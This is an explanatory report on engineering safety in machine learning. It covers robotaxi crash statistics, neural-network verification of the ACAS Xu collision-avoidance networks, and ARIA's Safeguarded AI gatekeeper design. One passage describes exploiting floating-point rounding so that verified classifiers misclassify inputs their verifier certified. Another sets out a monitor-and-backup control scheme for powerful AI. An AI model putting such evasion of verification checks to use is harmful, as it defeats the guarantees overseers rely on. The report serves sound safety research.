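RSS was supposed to avoid statistics, but a car still has to estimate probabilities when it judges whether the road is icy. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, the IBM researcher Varshney (2016) puts probability at the centre of safety, which he defines as reducing or minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. He counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a poor song recommendation is not a safety problem.

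Risk, in this definition, is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain. A company with years of records from Phoenix can estimate how often other drivers there run red lights, so it can treat that hazard as risk. If its cars have never driven in snow, the company faces epistemic uncertainty about how they would behave in a blizzard.

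Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, which for a model h is

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the correct answer, L is the loss function that scores the error, and E is the average over all the cases the model could be given. Since nobody has all those cases, engineers minimise the average loss over the training examples.

A model with a low average error rate can still be dangerous. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is an overturned lorry. Detector A misses 1% of obstacles of every kind. Detector B misses 0.5% of ordinary obstacles and every overturned lorry, so it misses about 0.6% overall. Training to minimise average loss favours B, even though a car relying on it would fail to brake for overturned lorries.

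Weighting lorries more heavily would fix the problem in this example, because the engineer knows about the lorries. Varshney is mainly concerned with what engineers don't know. They may not foresee a distribution shift. Even without one, some situations may be so rare that the training examples contain none of them, and the model's behaviour there depends on its design rather than on evidence. A model may also make only a few decisions, so good average performance gives little assurance to the handful of patients it diagnoses. The loss function also usually scores prediction errors, not injuries or deaths.

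Varshney takes four strategies from older branches of engineering. The robotaxi examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from his paper.

| Strategy | Traditional example | In machine learning | In a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; inputs that actually cause the outcome | Staying off freeways |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its intended load | Training for the worst plausible conditions as well as the average | A longer following distance |
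| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer when unsure | Stopping, or asking a remote assistant |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warnings | Open code and data; tools that warn inexperienced users | Publishing crash records |

Safe fail is difficult to achieve. A model usually treats a case as doubtful when it lies near the boundary between two answers. Where the model had no training examples, however, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary, so the model can be confidently wrong about cases unlike those it was trained on. Handing the decision to a person also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that where milliseconds matter, the only option is an automatic stop, like the dead man's switch on a train. Stopping can also do harm if the software chooses the wrong place, as happened when the Cruise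 robotaxi tried to pull over.

Safety reserves have the same problem as b_max. Varshney represents the unknown conditions by θ and suggests minimising the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ), where R*(θ) is the risk of the best model engineers could have built had they known θ. Somebody has to decide which values of θ to allow. If they allow every conceivable condition, the model becomes as overcautious as a car that treats the traffic ahead as stationary.

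The definition also gives no way to weigh its two parts against each other, so it cannot rank a car with a known, moderate crash rate against a new one that seems better but has hardly driven. Still, it explains why a crash rate is only part of the evidence, because the rate measures risk in the places where the cars have already driven.

### The rule of three and the miles argument

Measuring even that part takes a lot of driving when the harm is rare. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

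(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials is called the "rule of three". If a surgeon's first 300 patients all survive, we can rule out a death rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse than this, a company would need them to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12½ years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash happened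 in that time, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had made a similar argument for RSS with a much smaller figure, 30 million miles. They assumed one fatal accident per million hours at an average of 30 mph, which is about three times RAND's rate per mile. They also required only 1/p miles, where p is the rate of fatal accidents per mile, and a car as dangerous as the average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. Correcting both the rate and the required distance brings their figure to RAND's, which strengthens their case against relying on mileage. They want cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate by their method. They also think the count would have to restart whenever anyone changed the planning software.

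Some miles are also better evidence of safety than others. A company could collect millions of miles on empty roads at night, and the calculation would count each the same as a mile through a crowded city centre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that simulated miles don't solve the problem, because showing that a simulator predicts how people will react to a new driving style is as hard as testing the driving itself.

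### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. That doesn't complete RAND's test, because the company doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. It says that it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in them. For less severe outcomes, which happen more often, it publishes these comparisons:

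| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% lower and those involving cyclists 86% lower. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Luck could not plausibly explain the gap. A fleet expected to have eight of these crashes would have three or fewer only about 4% of the time, and even eight would be 86% below the benchmark. The reduction in these crashes has also held up as the fleet grew, from 92% in an earlier Waymo update to 94% at 220 million miles, although each total includes the miles before it.

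Waymo's figures come from crash reports the company must file with NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them go unreported to the police.

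It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

Companies have an interest in the results when they assess their own products, so outside studies are valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, but people seldom call the police over a scratch. The researchers therefore read every report and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had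 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which reports are counted as crashes. Waymo had filed 372 driverless reports, of which the researchers judged 25 to be police-reportable and 39 possibly so. Counting only the 25 would give 88% fewer crashes than human drivers, while counting all 372 would give 83% more. The second figure is not a fair comparison, because it sets every robotaxi scrape against only the human crashes that reached the police. The researchers cautiously included the doubtful cases, and the reports they classed as reportable were much more likely to mention police involvement.

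The result also depends on the choice of human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers' is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5 of this difference. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo compares its cars with drivers on the dense city streets where they mostly operate, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer, but it makes the result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Even in the least favourable comparison, Waymo's own injury-crash rate is 47% below the IIHS benchmark.

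The results by city are less stable. The IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) noted that the Austin sample was small. The study included only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

A crash count without mileage would be misleading. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell. Mileage also has a weakness, because a robotaxi can drive with nobody inside. Hubbard (2026) used state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger.

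Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which lowers their injury rate because there is no one inside to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer about how well the cars drive, but it doesn't address the extra traffic. If a robotaxi drives two miles in total for every mile it carries someone, its injury rate per useful mile doubles, and the reduction shrinks from 82% to roughly 65%. That is still a large benefit for someone who would otherwise have driven, but not for someone who would have taken the train.

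These figures mostly do not capture the epistemic uncertainty in Varshney's definition. Waymo's totals come from cities with little or no snow, and the main comparison excludes freeways. The totals also combine many versions of the software. At Waymo's reported four million miles a week, a single version would need about 16 months to cover RAND's 275 million miles, and engineers would have replaced it by then. The figures also do not apply to other companies. The IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no national rule requires operators to publish their mileage and the others release little or none. The institute's president, David Harkey, therefore restricted the conclusion in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) to safer driving "on a limited scale".

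### How safe is safe enough?

On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are better than the average driver in the places where they operate. Both Waymo and the IIHS researchers say that this comparison does not settle whether the cars are safe.

"Better than the average driver" is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. If cars only slightly better than RAND's benchmark drove all the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, nearly 35,000 people would still die annually. Under the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, one death per billion hours of driving, about 107 would die. They based the target partly on aviation standards and reasoned that society would not tolerate machines that kill as often as human drivers do. Their reasoning is a guess about public opinion, though it may be right, and no public body has adopted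 the target.

The best argument for the lower standard is that waiting leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only marginally better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. If the only aim is to reduce total deaths, this is hard to dispute, provided that the cars are in fact better and that early crashes don't turn the public against them. Uber and Cruise each ended their self-driving programmes after one notorious crash.

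People judge risks by more than the total harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that society accepts hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens in commercial aircraft. This may be partly because drivers feel that they can protect themselves, while airline passengers know that they can't. Unlike a robotaxi's passenger, who chose to get in, a pedestrian has not chosen the risk and may care less about the city's average crash rate than about whether the car will stop for her. The average can also improve while one group of road users becomes worse off, a conflict that is sharper when a public agency's software decides whom to suspect of fraud.

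Waymo's standard for releasing its software is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the car industry's safety standards. ISO 26262, which covers vehicle electronics, defines an unreasonable risk as one that people would judge unacceptable in a certain context under "valid societal moral concepts". Waymo's safety case breaks the system into possible hazards and sets criteria for them that the software must meet before release.

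This standard covers specific faults that an average can hide. A fleet that injures 80% fewer people than human drivers do would easily pass a comparison with the average driver, even if it regularly failed to notice children stepping out from behind parked cars. If engineers know about the fault and could correct it in a month, continuing to drive past schools in the meantime is an unreasonable risk, however many crashes the fleet prevents elsewhere. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The fleet's average does not show whether Waymo should have prevented the crash.

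"Unreasonable" is a weak standard because it has no numerical threshold, and Waymo sets its own acceptance criteria. A company could call almost any remaining risk reasonable, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. The crash rate is a check on that judgement, because a company whose cars injure more people than human drivers do cannot plausibly claim that its criteria were strict enough. It therefore makes sense to require both an argument about each hazard before release and a measured crash rate afterwards that is lower than human drivers'.

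A stricter comparison would also help. To judge how well its cars avoid collisions, Waymo has compared them with a model of an unimpaired driver who keeps their eyes on the road. This standard is closer to what a pedestrian could reasonably expect, but it is difficult to turn into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Regulators could take two initial steps without solving that problem. They could choose the values in Mobileye's formula, as the company has asked since 2017, and they could require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, as the IIHS researchers want. Until every operator reports its mileage, a regulator that set an acceptable crash rate could apply it only to companies that volunteer those figures.

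## Mathematical verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Mobileye's proof concerns a formula that its engineers wrote. A trained neural network is harder to reason about, because nobody wrote its rules and its behaviour depends on thousands of parameters that mean little individually. Researchers can still prove some properties of such networks, and since 2017 a standard test case has been a set of small networks that compute which way a drone should turn to avoid another aircraft.

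### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The advisory depends on seven inputs:

- ρ: the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
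- θ: the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- ψ: the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- v_own and v_int: the speeds of the drone and the intruder, in feet per second
- τ: the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers originally calculated the best advisory for a very large number of situations and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than 2 GB, which is too much for older aircraft computers according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, so each network takes only the other five inputs. Each has six hidden layers with 300 units in total and about 13,000 parameters. The network gives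 every advisory a score, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

An engineer can check every entry in a table, but a network also produces outputs for all the points between those entries. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can rule out a bad output between the tested points. They wrote a program, also called Reluplex, to prove that there is none.

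### Splitting a network into cases

Each hidden unit in these networks is a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input *x*, two ReLUs *a* and *b*, and one output *y*:

*a* = max(0, *x*)
*b* = max(0, −*x*)
*y* = *a* + *b*

(They describe the output as identical to the input, but with these equations that is true only when *x* is zero or more. For a negative *x* the output is −*x*.)

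Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. A verifier looks for a violation by considering both states of each unit.

| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Possible *x* | Output | Can *y* exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its input | Zero | 0 to 1 | *y* = *x* | No |
| Zero | Passes its input | −1 to 0 | *y* = −*x* | No |
| Passes its input | Passes its input | 0 only | *y* = *x* − *x* = 0 | No |
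| Zero | Zero | 0 only | *y* = 0 | No |

Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, can determine whether any value of *x* violates the property. No case contains a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them. It works out the range of values each unit can receive, which often fixes the unit's state. If *x* is between 0.2 and 1, for example, *b* must be zero and *a* must pass on its input, which leaves one case. In the ACAS Xu networks, trying both states for about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others.

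Reluplex also delays splitting. It starts with values that may break the network's rules and repairs them one at a time. To check whether *y* can reach 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1, it sets everything to zero, raises *y* to 0.5, raises *a* to match *y*, and then raises *x* to match *a*. All the rules now hold, so it has found an answer without splitting. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. This works well in practice, but Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

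### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. In words, property 3 states that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with angles in radians and *s* for an advisory's score:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ *s*(clear) > the lowest of the other four scores

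Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tried, in just under eight hours altogether.

Property 8 applies to the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a τ of 100 seconds. If the intruder is behind the drone on its right and flying in roughly the same direction, the network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
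⇒ *s*(clear) or *s*(weak left) is the lowest score

After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that violates this property. The network disagreed with the original table on that input. Simulations had also revealed this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. Reluplex took more than four and a half days to prove that property 1 held on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on property 7.

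The most instructive result concerns property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks. People then examined the failures and judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property. Reluplex could show that the networks violated the property, but not which of the two was wrong.

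A verdict of "violated" also leaves out how many inputs are affected. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) presents a method for counting them. It finds that at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs violate property 2 on one of the networks, which an engineer would treat very differently from a single violation.

### Rounding errors

The case split assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every step. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to slightly more than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Reluplex needs millions of steps on a large network, and exact arithmetic would make the program at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues therefore used rounded numbers, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

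Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They worked with small image classifiers and a different verifier, MIPVerify. They darkened a picture until the verifier would only just certify that no small change could alter its label. Then they took the most vulnerable picture within the certified range and altered its pixels by less than a millionth. They tested 64 pictures with five ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a misclassified picture that the verifier had ruled out.

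Jia and Rinard deliberately chose pictures at the very edge of the guarantee, so a quarter is not the error rate in ordinary use. Later work, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), also found violations around unaltered test pictures. Jia and Rinard did not test ACAS Xu, where a rounding error would probably change the advisory only when two scores are almost equal, which is often when the choice matters least. Rounding errors are a more serious problem if someone deliberately searches for inputs that trigger them.

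One remedy is to round cautiously, so that the verifier's limits always include the true value. But the limits then depend on how the network's own calculations are rounded, which varies between chips and software libraries, so a proof for one computer may not apply to another.

### A verified network in a moving aircraft

Property 3 also shows how little a proof about one advisory can mean for safety. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, only an earlier advisory could have prevented one.

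Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in a loop with moving aircraft. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.3 million groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, to find which earlier positions could have led there under the network's advisories. If this led back to positions where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range, they had found an encounter that started safely and ended in a near-collision.

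The verification rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network, to keep the number of combinations finite. It then replayed each encounter without rounding to check that the encounter was real.

Finding a counterexample usually took less than a minute. In some, a slow drone began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but it was already too late. In another, more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder coming up behind it, and the system turned it back into that path.

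Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Batches averaged 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and most had none when the aircraft started at different altitudes.

The rounded version of the system was proved safe for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in a proof that took 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it was again unsafe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already proved closed-loop safety for two simplified systems inspired by the ACAS X family, so such proofs are possible.

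None of this contradicts Katz and colleagues, who left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions. The case is an unusually clear example of Leveson's distinction between a component and a system. The networks could satisfy all ten properties and the aircraft could still collide, because the constraint that matters is that the aircraft stay apart, which no single advisory can satisfy or violate. Real aircraft also face noisy sensors, delays and intruders that turn, which Bak and Tran left out.

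Bak and Tran's results do not show that the prototype would do more harm than good, because it may prevent many more collisions than it causes. Developers have usually assessed these systems by comparing the average number of collisions in simulations with and without them. Bak and Tran object that this average hides the collisions that the system itself causes. Waymo's crash rate likewise hides the crashes that its driving system causes.

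### Why the method transfers poorly to cameras

ACAS Xu takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so an engineer can write "the intruder is close and directly ahead" as a few inequalities. But a camera's inputs are the brightness values of perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can write down what a person looks like in those terms, as in the sliding door example.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists this as one of five obstacles to proving AI systems correct. Its examples come from driving; the comparison with ACAS Xu in the table is this report's own illustration.

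| Obstacle | ACAS Xu | A pedestrian detector in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Two aircraft, described by a few numbers | Nobody can list everything that might appear in a street |
| Specifying correct behaviour | Inequalities on distance, angle and speed | No formula for "pedestrian" |
| Modelling a system that learns | 300 units per network, fixed after training | Millions of parameters, which engineers keep updating |
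| Computing power for tests and proofs | Hours or days per property in 2017 | Often too much, even for small pictures |
| Building correctness in from the start | The table supplies unlimited training examples | People have to collect and label photographs |

Researchers usually get around the second obstacle by proving robustness to small pixel changes, one labelled picture at a time. This helps against an attacker who tampers with images, but a proof for one picture does not cover the next. The National Academies committee also points out that changes such as bad weather often do not correspond to any simple set of pixel changes.

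Seshia and colleagues suggest not specifying the detector at all. Engineers should specify what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object, which they can write down without mentioning pedestrians or pixels. This is the right thing to specify, for the same reason that Bak and Tran's question was better than property 3. But to prove it, the engineers need a mathematical description of how a street full of people turns into pixels, so much of the difficulty moves from the specification to the model of the environment. (The Safeguarded AI programme is an attempt to build guarantees on such models.)

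Researchers have tried this on a small scale by using a second network to produce the pictures. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test problem in which one network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, which is a meaningful property that can be written as inequalities. The proof covers only images that the first network can draw, so someone still has to judge whether they look enough like real roads.

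### How large the networks are now

The competition, an annual comparison of verification programs on shared problems, has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 16 groups of problems in the main track. In July 2026 there were 13 programs and 24 groups, containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. Vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague produced in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. ACAS Xu is still among the problems, but each check now has a limit of 116 seconds.

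Unlike Reluplex, the best programs calculate limits on what each layer can output and split into cases only where those limits are too loose. In the two-unit network, with *x* between −1 and 1, each unit's output is at most 1, so a crude limit on *y* is 2, which is too loose to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. α,β-CROWN uses limits that depend on *x*. Over this range, *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These limits add up to exactly 1, which proves the property without any split. Graphics chips can do such calculations for many cases at once.

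The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 7.5 million. However, size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, is used in only 18 problems, and in some of those only one pixel can change. The image classifiers built on transformers, the design behind language models, have at most 76,000 parameters because they are so hard to verify.

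Training a network to be provably robust also makes it less accurate. One of the competition's newer groups uses networks trained this way on small pictures of ten kinds of object. One of these networks labels 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that it labels 35% correctly even if each pixel's brightness changes by up to about 3%, rates too low for a detector in a car. Even with this training, about 5% of 60,000 attempted proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

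The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, and that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The 2026 results are better but do not change that conclusion.

The verifiers also produce errors. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a program with a late bug gave 955. The organisers rewrote their rules because of problems with rounding. The old rules allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits slightly, so two programs could give opposite answers and both be right under those rules. In the long run, the organisers want every program that reports "no violation" to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

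### The incompleteness result

Verifiers fail on large networks because the calculations take too long. Hasan argued in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (April 2026) that verification also has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of a string of digits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there is no pattern to exploit.

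Hasan encodes a situation, an AI system's output and a safety policy as a single string *x*, and writes P(*x*) for "the output satisfies the policy". The theorem covers any formal system of proof that never proves a falsehood and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large number *n*, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*

To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could then list all the system's proofs until it reached a proof of such a statement, and print the *x* in that statement. The program must contain the rules of the proof system, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number *n*, which takes about 20. So a program of roughly 10,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

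The argument is sound and goes back to work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in 1974, but it does not depend on the safety policy. The proof would work just as well if P(*x*) meant "*x* has an even number of digits", which can be proved by counting, because the part the system cannot prove is that *x* is complex.

Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the safe cases above a given complexity, but this does not follow. If a computer can check the policy by calculation, for instance whether two aircraft are at least 500 feet apart, then the calculation is itself a proof of P(*x*), however complex *x* is. Property 3 is a different kind of counterexample. In exact arithmetic, its proof covers the whole range from 1,500 to 1,800 feet at once. That includes a distance with a million random decimal places, and the number doesn't have to appear in the proof.

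Hasan advises having each output carry its own proof of compliance, which others can check, much as the competition's organisers want for their verifiers. This practical advice is better than the conclusion, but it depends on P(*x*) being provable for complex cases, because otherwise there would be no proof to attach.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The same is true of many questions about whether a program will ever do something forbidden. No verifier can answer these questions for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program stops. The limit does not apply to a single pass through one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has a finite number of cases, so a verifier with exact arithmetic and enough time would always reach an answer.

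## The Safeguarded AI programme

Bak and Tran needed a mathematical model of aircraft flight to show that aircraft following ACAS Xu could still collide. Proving that an AI system is safe in use requires a similar model of its surroundings. Since 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has been trying to make such proofs possible for much more capable systems. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*.

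### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The programme belongs to a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define and defend. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier listed the obstacles to proving AI systems correct. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

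- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Under their definition, the world model must also cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and the specification should express society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

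A hot-water tank shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the water is *x* degrees warmer. Every hour the water loses a tenth of that difference, and an AI controller adds *u* degrees of heat, up to a maximum of 4. The world model is then

*x*(next hour) = 0.9 · *x* + *u*, with 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 4

The specification is that the water must never exceed 60 °C, so that it doesn't scald anyone. In symbols, this is *x* ≤ 40. The proof is that if *x* is at most 40 now, then in an hour it is at most 0.9 × 40 + 4 = 40, so water that starts within the limit stays within it.

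The controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters, because the proof does not depend on how it chooses *u*. The proof requires only that something keep *u* at or below 4. This matters because verifiers cannot handle networks of that size. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says the weights of even small language models are intractable to reason about. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, largely agrees, but replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach does not require guarantees about large AI models themselves.

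Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if engineers managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | Standard tests |
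| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Random variations on a test template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks define some terms | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in pieces and people audit | Automated search that also looks inside the system |
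| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A limit that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

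The numbers are not comparable across columns, and a system can score high in one and low in another. Reluplex's proof of property 3 would reach level 9 as a verifier if computers used exact arithmetic, but it used no world model and a very narrow specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which excludes red-teaming and every other kind of testing that developers now rely on.

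### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out ARIA's original plan as the programme's first director. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI and the world and let the AI act only within limits that someone had proved safe. One of his suggested uses was balancing an electricity grid, where the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers and an AI model adapted for the purpose write a world model of the grid and a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. People audit both.
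2. Another adapted model becomes the controller, through training that makes it easier to verify.
3. A third searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes it out as a certificate.
4. A small program checks the certificate. The controller starts work only if the certificate is valid.
5. A monitor compares the real grid with the world model's predictions. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over.

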